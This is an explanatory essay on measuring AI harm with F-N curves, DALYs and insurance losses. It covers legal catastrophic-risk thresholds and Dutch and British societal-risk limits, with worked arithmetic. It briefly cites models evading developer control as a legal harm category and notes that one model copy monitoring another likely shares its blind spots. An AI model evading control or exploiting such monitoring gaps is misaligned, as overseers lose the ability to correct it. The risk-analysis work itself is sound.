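# F-N curves, disability-adjusted life years and insurance losses as units for AI harm

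## Why AI harm needs a unit, and three candidates

People who manage the risks of artificial intelligence have to compare very different kinds of harm. A company about to release a model has limited testers and time, which it must divide among checking whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, whether it could break into a power company's network, and whether it could enable everyday harms such as fraud with cloned voices. A regulator makes much the same decision when it hires inspectors. An outbreak kills people and makes them ill, a power failure mostly stops them working, and fraud takes their money, so counting any one of these losses leaves out most of the other two.

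Commensuration means putting different harms into one unit so that people can compare or add them. Many people dislike the idea, and some questions don't require it. For example, people can compare two biological scenarios by deaths alone. But dividing a budget among several kinds of harm requires weighing them against each other. A manager who moves a tester from fraud to biology acts as if the biological harm the tester will prevent outweighs the fraud they would have prevented. A written unit at least lets other people check that judgement. However, a number can make a guess look like a measurement, and people tend to stop discussing whatever the unit leaves out.

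### What laws and companies now count as severe

Lawmakers and AI companies have begun to express severe harm in deaths and dollars. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the largest AI models. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text as reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

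New York's RAISE Act originally set a higher threshold of 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The legislature then replaced the whole text. The new version, Senate bill S. 8828, uses California's definition almost word for word, and a separate clause excludes falls in share value from property damage. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

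OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which explains how the company tracks dangerous capabilities, sets a much higher threshold. A footnote defines "severe harm" in terms of thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars.

| Text | Harm to people | Harm in money | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
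| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California, with loss of share value excluded | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | A plausible causal pathway |

OpenAI now uses both scales. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties, gives the figures of 50 fatalities and $1 billion, and notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The two definitions differ by a factor of at least 20 in people and 100 in money. They may change again, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached or reached the framework's highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

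Dividing the dollars by the people in each pair of figures gives a rough exchange rate between damage and deaths. For $1 billion and 50 people, it is $20 million a person. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft of SB 53 set the bar at more than 100 people, with the same $1 billion, which gives $10 million a person. The implied dollar figure per person therefore doubled while the bill was in the legislature, probably without anyone intending to set one. At the low end of OpenAI's ranges, a thousand people and $100 billion, the rate is about $100 million, ten times the rate in the earlier draft of SB 53. It would be unfair to read much into these rates, because putting "or" between two figures does not commit anyone to treating them as equal, and a serious injury counts the same as a death under both state laws.

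Three invented cases show how much depends on the wording. In the first, a model helps someone start an outbreak that kills 200 people and costs $1 billion. In the second, a cyberattack by another model cuts off a region's power for three days, killing 20 people and costing $5 billion, nearly all of it in lost output. In the third, a model runs a fraud that takes $1,500 from each of 2 million people, $3 billion in all, and kills nobody. The outbreak ranks first by deaths but last by cost, behind the power failure and the fraud. The outbreak clearly meets the state laws' threshold. The power failure may not, since lost output is an indirect loss and the laws count damage to property. The fraud meets it only if it counts as one incident rather than 2 million, and neither law's list of definitions settles where one incident stops and the next begins. None of the three comes near OpenAI's definition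 of severe harm.

All of these figures describe how large a harm must be, but the texts include almost nothing on how likely it must be. A one-in-ten chance of killing 60 people is a very different risk from a one-in-a-million chance, and the words "foreseeable and material" give no number for deciding which of them counts. OpenAI goes a little further in its Frontier Governance Framework. The company writes that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also considers the scale and probability of harm when it decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, but it gives no number for how probable a harm may be. Instead, it sets out tiers of capability and judges from the evidence as a whole whether a model has reached one.

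### Three methods from other fields

Some researchers have proposed severity scales specifically for AI, but F-N curves, disability-adjusted life years and insurance losses have been used for decades, and the mistakes people made in using them are known.

Industrial safety uses the F-N curve, a graph of the yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more people. Engineers draw one for a chemical plant or a dam, and planning authorities use it to decide whether to allow the plant near housing, or new housing near the plant. They judge the risk too high if the curve rises above a limit line. The graph covers deaths but not injuries or financial losses. It groups deaths by event, so a hundred deaths in one explosion look different from a hundred accidents that each kill one person.

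Health economists use disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, each equal to one lost year of healthy life. The World Health Organization and national health ministries use them to compare diseases and to help choose which programmes to pay for. A person who dies with 40 years of expected life remaining adds 40 DALYs. Each year lived with an illness adds that illness's disability weight, a number from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death, so ten years at a weight of 0.2 add 2 DALYs. Illness and death therefore go into one total, but the total is the same whether the deaths came on one day or over ten years.

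Insurers measure harm in money. They simulate many thousands of possible storms, earthquakes or cyberattacks and calculate the yearly chance that their losses will exceed each amount. The resulting exceedance probability curve helps them decide how much capital to hold against a bad year. The same simulations give the average annual loss, which is their starting point for setting a premium. Insurers most need to know the insured loss, the part that policies pay. It counts a death only as a payment, and it may be a small part of the total loss from a new kind of harm.

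### Frequency, probability and expected deaths

These methods share some arithmetic. Frequency is the number of events to expect in a year, and it can be greater than one: a city may have twelve fatal fires a year. Probability is the chance that something happens at all, and it cannot pass one. If events arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one event in *t* years at a yearly frequency *f* is

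P = 1 − e^(−f·t)

At a frequency of 0.01 events a year, the chance of at least one event in a single year is 0.995%. Frequency and probability are nearly equal for rare events, so people use them interchangeably. Over 30 years the chance rises to about 26%. At a frequency of 2 events a year, the chance for one year is 86%. These figures assume a steady rate, which is reasonable for lightning strikes but not for AI, because the models change every few months and other attackers can learn from one successful attack.

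The expected value is the average outcome, with each possibility weighted by how often it happens. For deaths:

expected deaths per year = Σ (frequency of each event × deaths in that event)

A hazard that kills one person ten times a year and a hazard that kills 10,000 people once in a thousand years both have ten expected deaths a year. But in almost every year the second kills no one, and a century of records would most likely contain no instance of it. One of the main disputes about F-N curves is whether the two hazards are equally bad. Knowing how often the second occurs is a separate problem, and for AI it is the harder one.

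Numbers with this range do not fit on an ordinary graph. If a point for 10 million deaths stood one metre along the axis, a point for 1,000 deaths would stand a tenth of a millimetre from the start. On a logarithmic axis, each equal step multiplies the value by ten, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 1 million to 10 million, and the whole range fits. However, large differences look small, since doubling the number of deaths moves a point by less than a third of a step. Zero also cannot be plotted on a logarithmic axis.

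### Individual risk, societal risk and ALARP

Safety regulators distinguish individual risk from societal risk. Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard kills a particular person. Societal risk is the relation between how often accidents happen and how many people each one kills. Suppose a tank has a one in 10,000 chance of exploding each year, and an explosion would kill everyone inside the fence. Each person inside has an individual risk of one in 10,000 a year, whether the site holds one guard or a thousand workers. The societal risk is greater with a thousand workers because the same explosion would kill all of them.

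The gap between individual and societal risk becomes extreme for very large, rare events. Suppose a pandemic that would kill 8 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. Each person's risk of dying in it is one in a million a year, which most people would ignore, but expected deaths are 8,000 a year. A regulator who looked only at individual risk would see little reason to act. Looking only at societal risk can also mislead, because a hazard that kills a few people a year, always from the same small group of workers, can seem minor even if it is intolerable for those workers.

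A limit on either kind of risk shows which risks are too high, but not how much further to reduce a risk that is already under the limit. British safety law answers this with ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains. The principle comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a mining case in which the Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. Suppose a safety valve costs $3 million a year and prevents 0.2 expected deaths a year, and the regulator values preventing a death at $10 million. The valve then costs one and a half times its $2 million gain. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would let the company refuse to fit it, but ALARP would normally require it, because the cost is not grossly more than the gain. If the valve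 cost $100 million a year, fifty times the gain, the company could refuse. The law sets no exact ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. The calculation also depends on an exchange rate between deaths and money, so a regulator that uses ALARP has already accepted some commensuration.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a rule might require the frequency of AI-caused events with 1,000 or more deaths to stay below one in 10,000 a year. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats. A "Critical" model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat,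 or could complete the laboratory work for a biological threat without a human. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for High models, and during development as well for Critical ones.

In September 2026 OpenAI put its model Astra in the Critical class for cybersecurity, the first to get that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* bases the rating on the model's ability, with suitable tools and access, to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This finding is about ability and includes no estimate of how many attacks will follow or what they will cost.

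The case for capability thresholds is practical. A company can test a model's abilities before release, while a risk estimate requires a forecast of what strangers will do with it. The trouble is that the same ability can go with very different risks, depending on the safeguards, the number of users and the state of the defences. For deliberate misuse, the missing steps look roughly like this:

added deaths per year = attempts per year × rise in the chance of success × deaths per success

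If there are five attempts a year, the chance of success rises from 1% to 3%, and each success kills 1,000 people, the expected increase is 100 deaths a year. Capability tests mainly help estimate the change in the chance of success, so the same test results are also compatible with an increase of 10 deaths a year if there is one attempt every two years, or 1,000 if there are 50 attempts a year.

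### Four tests for a unit

A unit that works for chemical plants or hospital budgets may fail for AI, and it can fail in four separate ways.

A unit for AI harm should measure a quantity that people can estimate. Insurers have long records of storms, and health ministries have death certificates, but most severe AI harms have no such record. Estimates must therefore come from expert judgement and from models of how an attack or accident would unfold. An estimate that is uncertain by a factor of a hundred can still be useful if the options being compared differ by a factor of a million.

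A unit should cover the harms that matter. A count of deaths leaves out the fraud in the example above, and insured losses leave out most of what an uninsured victim suffers. A definition of harm can also exclude a lot. Under OpenAI's criteria for the capabilities it tracks most closely, the harm has to be severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Everyday fraud would fail at least one of those conditions, however large the yearly total.

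A unit for AI harm should let analysts add up harms without double counting. A cyberattack on a hospital may appear in one list as a cyber incident and in another as a health harm. If an analyst puts a money value on patients' deaths and then adds the compensation paid to their families, the total counts those deaths twice.

An F-N curve with a limit line leads to a decision, because a plant whose curve crosses the line must change something or close. A total of DALYs or dollars leads to one only when combined with something else, such as a budget to divide or a price at which to stop spending. Both state laws use the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to trigger duties to assess, publish and report, but neither sets a level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model.

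## How to draw an F-N curve

To draw an F-N curve, engineers list possible accidents and estimate how often each will happen and how many people it would kill. They sort the list by deaths and add up the frequencies, starting from the deadliest accident. They then plot the running total, F, against the number of deaths, N, on logarithmic axes.

A hypothetical chemical plant can have only three kinds of accident. A leaking valve would kill 2 people and happens once in 1,000 years on average. A burst pipe would kill 20 and happens once in 10,000 years, and a ruptured storage tank would kill 200 and happens once in a million years.

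| Accident | Deaths (N) | Frequency a year | F, frequency of N or more deaths | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruptured tank | 200 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0002 |
| Burst pipe | 20 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.002 |
| Leaking valve | 2 | 10⁻³ | 1.101 × 10⁻³ | 0.002 |
| Total | | | | 0.0042 |

The result is a staircase that is flat at 1.101 × 10⁻³ up to 2 deaths, drops to 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ until 20, then drops to 10⁻⁶ and ends at 200. The height at 10 deaths is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ because the burst pipe and the ruptured tank both kill 10 or more people, although no accident on the list kills exactly 10. People easily misread this cumulative scale. *Risk Criteria* (Lewis, 2007), a paper on safety limits in the oil and chemical industries, lists it among the method's drawbacks, especially for readers who are not risk specialists.

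On ordinary axes, the area under the staircase equals the expected deaths. It consists of three rectangles:

(2 × 0.001101) + (18 × 0.000101) + (180 × 0.000001) = 0.0042

The burst pipe raises the curve by its frequency, 10⁻⁴, from 0 to 20 deaths. This adds a strip 20 wide and 10⁻⁴ high, whose area of 0.002 is the pipe's expected deaths. Every accident on any list adds a strip in the same way, so the total area under the curve equals the total expected deaths.

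On logarithmic axes, the visible area under the curve no longer represents expected deaths. The range from 20 to 200 deaths looks as wide as the range from 2 to 20, but it contains only about 4% of the area on linear axes. Readers can't reliably tell by eye which of two plants has more expected deaths, so an analyst should print that number beside the graph. The number can't replace the graph, because very different curves can have the same area.

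For a real plant the list is much longer, because one leak can have many outcomes. Nussey, Pantony and Smallwood, in *Health and Safety Executive's Risk Assessment Tool RISKAT*, describe the procedure used at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. For each possible release of a toxic gas, a program works out the area where people would receive at least a chosen dose in each of several kinds of weather. It rotates that area through at least twelve wind directions and counts the people inside it for each one. Each combination of release, weather and wind direction gives a frequency and a number of people, and the program adds up these pairs as in the table above. In these curves, N is the number of people who receive the dose, which is not always the number who die.

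### Where the curve came from

The method grew out of nuclear safety. At a 1967 symposium, the British specialist F. R. Farmer proposed judging a reactor by plotting the frequency of each possible accident against its severity, according to Griesmeyer and Okrent's *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*. Farmer measured severity by the amount of radioactive iodine released, so the graph did not depend on how many people lived nearby. He compared each accident with a limit line instead of adding up the frequencies. He also suggested a ceiling of 0.01 premature deaths per reactor per year.

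The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) plotted deaths on the horizontal axis. It compared a curve for 100 reactors with curves for fires, dam failures, air crashes, earthquakes and other hazards, and concluded that the other hazards were about 10,000 times more likely than the reactors to kill large numbers of people. A similar graph showed property damage in dollars on the horizontal axis, much like an insurer's exceedance probability curve.

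Critics objected to putting those curves on one graph. As *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands* recounts, the curves for other disasters came from historical records, while the reactor curve came from models that nobody had been able to test against real accidents. The curves looked alike even though their reliability differed greatly. I expect any graph comparing AI with earthquakes to have the same problem.

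In Britain, HSE applied the method to Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where people lived close to several hazardous installations. An MP called the investigation the first of its kind in the country (Hansard, 1978). HSE published its findings in June 1978 and a second report in 1981. According to Connor, in *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'*, HSE later compared nuclear power with Canvey and found that 20 to 50 modern reactors together had about the same chance of killing some hundreds of people as the island's installations.

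### Where the frequencies come from, and how far they can be trusted

Nearly all the difficulty in drawing an F-N curve is in estimating the frequencies rather than adding them up. Analysts usually estimate them from a combination of records, fault trees and judgement.

Failure rates for common equipment can be estimated from records. If 10,000 similar valves have been in service for ten years and 20 of them have failed, the rate is 20 in 100,000 valve-years, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ per valve per year. But the valves in the records may be older or worse maintained than those at the plant. Nussey and colleagues write that published failure rates can differ by a factor of ten or more. Barrell's *Developments in the Control of Major Hazards* described the data as "scarce and unreliable" in 1984, after a decade of work on collecting them.

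A fault tree breaks a rare accident into more common failures that have records. Suppose a tank overflows only if its level gauge sticks (once in ten years), the alarm then fails (one chance in 100) and the operator notices nothing (one chance in ten). If these failures are independent, the expected rate of overflows is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ a year. But if the gauge and the alarm share a power supply that fails once in 100 years, that fault alone causes 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³ overflows a year, ten times the original estimate. Engineers call these common-mode failures, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* has a separate appendix on them. They matter a great deal for AI, because if a company uses one copy of a model to check another's work, both copies probably have the same blind spots.

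Analysts use judgement to fill any remaining gaps, including to allow for causes that no one has thought of. According to Nussey and colleagues, HSE concluded in 1988 that the risk from a nuclear power station might be up to ten times higher than the estimate based on plant failures, because of causes nobody could quantify.

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares analyses of the same ammonia storage plant that seven European teams made between 1998 and 2001. Six teams gave numerical frequencies for a common set of accidents, and their estimates differed by a factor of up to about 25,000. The coordinators then had them recalculate with the same pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries.

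| Accident | Lowest and highest first estimates, per year | After agreeing on assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-inch pipe breaks | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ (factor of 20,000) | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ (factor of 6) |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ (factor of 25,000) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.1 × 10⁻³ (factor of 14,000) |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ (factor of 100) | 10⁻⁸ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ (factor of 50) |
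| Truck's tank ruptures | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ (factor of 150) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ (factor of 3,100) |

The teams had assumed anything from 10 to 900 metres of pipe, a disagreement that better documentation can fix. The disagreement over the unloading arm is more worrying. One team had split the accident into four causes but had failure data for only one, and its guesses about the other three made up most of its total. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as about a factor of 10 to 100, except for the unloading arm. That is a little generous, because the range for the truck's tank grew.

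The teams agreed much more closely on the ranking of the accidents than on the size of their estimates. In the first round, all six put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to rank AI risks, but the teams were ranking similar accidents at one plant and shared some data. Ranking risks as different as an outbreak and a power failure is harder.

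Analysts also tend to be too sure of their figures. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. The Reactor Safety Study put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at a factor of five either way, which looks too narrow compared with the ammonia results.

Errors at the deadly end of the curve matter most. Suppose the tank at the invented plant ruptures once in 10,000 years, a hundred times more often than the engineers thought. The left end of the curve barely moves, from 1.101 × 10⁻³ to 1.2 × 10⁻³, but the right end rises a hundredfold, and expected deaths go from 0.0042 to 0.024 a year. With AI, most of the worry is about the right end, where records are thinnest, so a single line would be misleading. A band, or a separate curve for each team of experts, would be better.

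### What counts as one event

At a chemical plant, the event is usually obvious. For example, a tank bursts, and the people it kills die at about the same time and place. But the teams in the ammonia exercise disagreed about what "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank meant. Some assumed that the whole contents escaped into the air at once, others assumed that the outer concrete wall held the liquid, and one team assumed that 40% of the roof had broken.

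Deciding what counts as one event is much harder for software, because copies of one model can fail in many places at once. Suppose 400 hospitals use the same model to set drug doses, and about once in 50 years a faulty update kills one patient in each hospital within a week. This could be counted as one event with 400 deaths and a frequency of 0.02 a year, or as 400 events with one death each and an average frequency of 8 a year. Both counts give 8 expected deaths a year, but the first produces a low curve that extends to 400 deaths, while the second produces one that stops at a single death.

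People normally read separate events on an F-N curve as independent, so counting the deaths from the shared update separately would hide the fact that they happen together. With 8 independent deaths a year on average, a year without any would come about once in 3,000 years. With the shared update, 98% of years have no deaths, and in the other 2%, 400 people die in a week.

A sensible rule is to group deaths into one event if they share a cause and a failure in one place is a strong reason to expect the same failure elsewhere. The rule would group the deaths from the faulty update, but not those from two unrelated faults in the same model. It would also group the victims of a fraud or cyberattack that one attacker runs against many targets. The California and New York laws refer to a single incident without making clear whether that includes such a case.

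Time raises a similar problem. Suppose a model gives bad medical advice that kills 2 people a week, and its developer takes 30 weeks to notice and withdraw it. With a one-week limit on events, this is 30 events with 2 deaths each, but grouped by cause it is one event with 60 deaths. Grouping by cause makes the size of the event depend on how quickly somebody notices the problem. I think this is an advantage rather than a flaw, because the curve then shows the effect of faster monitoring. If the developer had withdrawn the model after three weeks, the event would have had 6 deaths.

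The curve also needs a stated scope. The Reactor Safety Study's curve covered 100 reactors, and the curve for a single average reactor would be a hundredth as high. An AI curve could cover one model, one company or the whole industry. Comparing a curve for one model with a curve for every chemical plant in a country would make the model look misleadingly safe.

### The frequency of something that has never happened

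A frequency of one in a million a year can mean that among a million similar plants, about one would have the accident each year. It does not mean that anyone expects the plant to run for a million years. We can check such a frequency at least roughly for tanks and valves, because there are many of them and they change slowly.

A record of *t* years without an accident rules out, with 95% confidence, only accident frequencies above 3/*t*. If accidents occur at a steady rate *f*, the chance of having none in *t* years is e^(−f·t), which falls to 5% when *f* is 3/*t*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could point to some 200 reactor-years of commercial operation without a fuel-melting accident. That record alone ruled out only frequencies above about one in 67 per reactor per year, so Rasmussen's team had to estimate any lower frequency from fault trees. The report acknowledged that the risks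 "had to be estimated, rather than measured". Confirming a frequency of one in a million per reactor per year by experience alone would take 3 million accident-free reactor-years.

The same arithmetic is nearly useless for AI. Three years in which no AI system caused an accident with 1,000 deaths would rule out only frequencies above one such accident a year. Even that limit assumes a steady accident rate, and the rate for AI is not steady.

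An AI "frequency" therefore has to be a degree of belief about a stated period, such as the next twelve months, given particular models and safeguards. If a forecaster puts the chance of an event at one in 1,000, they expect about one event to happen out of 1,000 different events they consider equally likely. These probabilities can properly be plotted as long as the label on the graph makes clear what they are and when they expire. Forecasters can test themselves on smaller events that happen often enough to check, although skill at predicting small incidents may not carry over to very large ones.

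Fault trees can still help an analyst break an attack's chance of success into component probabilities, such as the chance that the safeguards fail. But unlike a mechanical part, an attacker looks for ways around the safeguards, so multiplying these probabilities as if they were independent will often make the result too low. The list of paths may also be incomplete. *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands* quotes a critic of early risk analyses who compared this problem to throwing dice with an unknown number of faces.

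### Harms that never reach the graph

Even a carefully drawn F-N curve leaves out some harms. The Reactor Safety Study plotted a curve for tornadoes, which killed about 90 Americans a year, but not for car crashes, which killed about 55,000. A note under the graph gave a lack of data as the reason. Crashes could in principle go on such a graph, but nearly all of them would be crowded at its left edge, at one or two deaths each. The study's reactor curve covered only deaths soon after an accident and left out later cancers.

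Other harms have no event to plot. When polluted air shortens many lives slightly, no particular day or accident accounts for the deaths. In a later comparison of hazards for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, analysts had no record of catastrophes from coal, oil, gas or nuclear power generation, so they compared these energy sources only by expected deaths, without drawing a curve.

AI could easily cause harm of this kind. Suppose 200 million people ask a chatbot about their health, and its mistakes add one in a million to each person's yearly chance of dying. That would mean 200 expected deaths a year, spread so thinly that doctors might never connect them. A disaster that killed 10,000 people once in a hundred years would cause half as many expected deaths, but only the disaster would appear on the graph. An analyst who uses F-N curves for AI should list slow harms separately, in expected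 deaths a year, because otherwise they will look like zero.

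## How the Netherlands and Britain set limits on accidents that kill many people

An F-N curve describes a risk but doesn't show whether it is acceptable. To determine that, a regulator has to decide how often accidents of each size may happen. The Netherlands and Britain both did this by marking a limit on the F-N graph. Their limits for an accident with 50 deaths differ by a factor of 500, and in practice neither country treated its limit as absolute.

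### The formula for a limit line

Most limit lines have the form

F(N) ≤ C / N^α

where F(N) is again the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, defines such a line by its base point, its slope and its cut-offs.

The base point, C, is the highest yearly frequency allowed for accidents that kill at least one person. The aversion exponent, α, sets the slope of the limit line, which is straight on logarithmic axes. For each tenfold increase in deaths, the allowed frequency falls by a factor of 10^α. With C = 0.001 and α = 1, accidents with 10 or more deaths may happen at most once in 10,000 years, and accidents with 100 or more at most once in 100,000 years. With α = 2, the limits are once in 100,000 years and once in 10 million years. People still argue over whether α should be above 1.

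Cut-offs mark where the line begins and ends. A regulator may ignore accidents below some number of deaths, or forbid accidents above some number, however rare. It may also ignore accidents below some frequency, which keeps the list of accidents manageable but may exclude the deadliest ones.

### The Dutch guide value

Dutch authorities used C = 10⁻³ and α = 2 for each installation, and counted only accidents with 10 or more deaths. Their line therefore allowed accidents with 10 or more deaths at most once in 100,000 years, and accidents with 1,000 or more at most once in a billion years. The government adopted these figures in *Omgaan met risico's* ("Dealing with risks"), a 1989 policy paper. The Dutch term for societal risk is *groepsrisico*, or group risk.

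The line had less legal force than the Dutch limit on individual risk. A municipality could not allow homes where a person permanently outdoors would have more than a one-in-a-million chance a year of being killed. The line for group risk was only a guide value, as the Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving explains in *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing for Dutch municipalities and provinces. An authority could approve a plant, or a housing estate beside one, above the line if it gave its reasons. According to TU Delft, it also had to justify accepting a risk below the line.

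### The flood-defence rule

Dutch engineers also worked out a limit from the top down, beginning with the whole country. The government's Technical Advisory Committee on Water Defences proposed the rule

E(N) + k·σ(N) ≤ 100β

Here E(N) is the expected number of deaths per year from an activity across the country. The standard deviation, σ(N), is a measure of how much the yearly total typically differs from E(N), and k is the weight on σ(N) in the rule. The committee proposed k = 3.

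The policy factor β depends on how freely people take the risk and how much they gain from it. TU Delft lists 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving a car, 0.1 for flooding, and 0.01 for living near a factory. The committee based its approach on accident statistics, assuming that a society accepts the risks it lives with. This assumption is weak because people also live with risks they have never heard of or can't afford to escape.

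The standard deviation is what makes the rule averse to large accidents. If an accident has probability p in a year and kills exactly N people, then

σ = N√(p(1 − p))

Suppose one system has a 1% chance a year of killing one person, and another has a one-in-10,000 chance a year of killing 100. Both have 0.01 expected deaths a year, but the standard deviation σ is 0.0995 for the first system and 1.00 for the second. (The textbook's table prints 0.0099 for the first system, which is the variance.) With k = 3, the left side of the rule is 0.31 for the first system and 3.01 for the second, so the second is about ten times worse under the rule.

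To turn a national limit into a limit for one site, suppose there are N_A independent sites, each with a probability p of an accident that kills N people. The variances of independent sites add up, so for small p the national standard deviation is about N√(N_A·p). For rare, large accidents the expected deaths are small compared with kσ. Leaving them out gives

k·N·√(N_A·p) ≤ 100β

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives

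p ≤ C / N², with C = (100β / (k√N_A))²

This is a limit line with α = 2, because the rule uses the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to N but only with the square root of p. With β = 0.03, k = 3 and N_A = 1,000, C is (3 / 94.9)², or 10⁻³, the same as the Dutch line for industry. Leaving out the expected deaths makes little difference here. If all 1,000 sites sat exactly on the line with accidents of 10 deaths, the expected deaths would be 0.1 a year, against a limit of 3.

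The formula for C appeared in 1998, after the government had adopted the Dutch line, so this match does not explain why the line was chosen. The match also needs a β of 0.03, while the textbook lists 0.01 for factories. With 0.01, C would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, nine times stricter. The calculation still shows what national total the line for a single plant implies.

The same formula gives a much higher limit line for floods. The Netherlands has about 100 dike rings, which are areas protected by flood defences and high ground. With that number and β = 0.1, C comes to 0.11, more than a hundred times the figure for industry. This is a worked example from TU Delft, not a legal limit. Since 2017, the legal standards have set maximum probabilities of failure for flood defences.

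In its cost-benefit analyses for flood defences, the Dutch government gives every death the same weight, however many people die at once. Jongejan's Delft thesis, *How safe is safe enough?* (2008), contrasts this with the Dutch F-N limit for industrial accidents, which gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people. He also argues against setting the same F-N limit for all activities, because reducing risk costs much more in some than in others. If he is right, a single F-N limit for every use of AI would also be a mistake.

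The assumption that sites fail independently matters even more for AI. If 1,000 sites all ran the same model and always failed together, the national standard deviation would be about 1,000 × N√p, instead of the 31.6 × N√p for independent sites. To stay within the same national limit, C would have to fall from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶. If a regulator divided the national limit among users of one model as if they were separate chemical plants, it could therefore allow accidents a thousand times too often.

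### The British point

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published a single point on the F-N graph instead of a line. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) proposes treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year. Below that frequency, the operator still has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

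The figure comes from HSE's studies of Canvey Island. Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers judged that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE took this as evidence of what society would accept. A government advisory committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous goods, but one political decision about one place is still weak evidence for a national limit.

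HSE set the point for a single major industrial activity, such as one company's units on one site, a pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. It warned that the point may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, and an AI model with millions of users resembles a chemical works even less than a dam does.

HSE used information from site operators to estimate the societal risk around all of Britain's major-hazard sites. About 50 of the roughly 1,400 sites exceeded the limit, according to O'Donnell's *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment for land use* (2009). HSE's *Progress with societal risk around onshore, non-nuclear major hazards* (2009), a notice for an HSE seminar that year, mentions about 55 sites likely to need revised policies.

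#### The risk integral

A full F-N analysis takes time and skill, and operators were reluctant to pay for one. HSE therefore gave its inspectors quicker tools, which reduced a site's societal risk to a single number called the risk integral:

risk integral = Σ (frequency of each accident × deaths^1.4)

With an exponent of 1, the risk integral would equal expected deaths. With an exponent of 1.4, one accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 631 accidents that kill one person each. At the invented plant from the previous section, the storage tank accounts for 5% of expected deaths but 15% of the risk integral.

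HSE needed a line through its single point to decide which values were too high. It chose a slope of −1, which gives F(N) ≤ 0.01/N. Adding up along that line from 1 to 1,000 deaths gives 0.075 expected deaths a year and a risk integral of 0.52, or 75,000 and 520,000 in millionths. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major-hazard sites and since withdrawn, gives the boundaries as 75,000 and about 500,000. HSE regarded the risk as broadly acceptable below 520 millionths of an expected death a year.

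HSE later lost confidence in the exponent after research questioned it, and told inspectors to rely on expected deaths, although its tools still calculated both numbers. The sample limit lines that O'Donnell published in 2009 also had a slope of −1.

#### A limit that HSE did not enforce

According to its guidance, HSE's policy was not to enforce risk reduction where the case for it rested only on societal risk. HSE asked operators to make cheap improvements voluntarily, and hoped for larger ones when old plants were due for replacement. It called the top band of societal risk "uncomfortably high", a milder term than the "intolerable" it used for the top band of individual risk.

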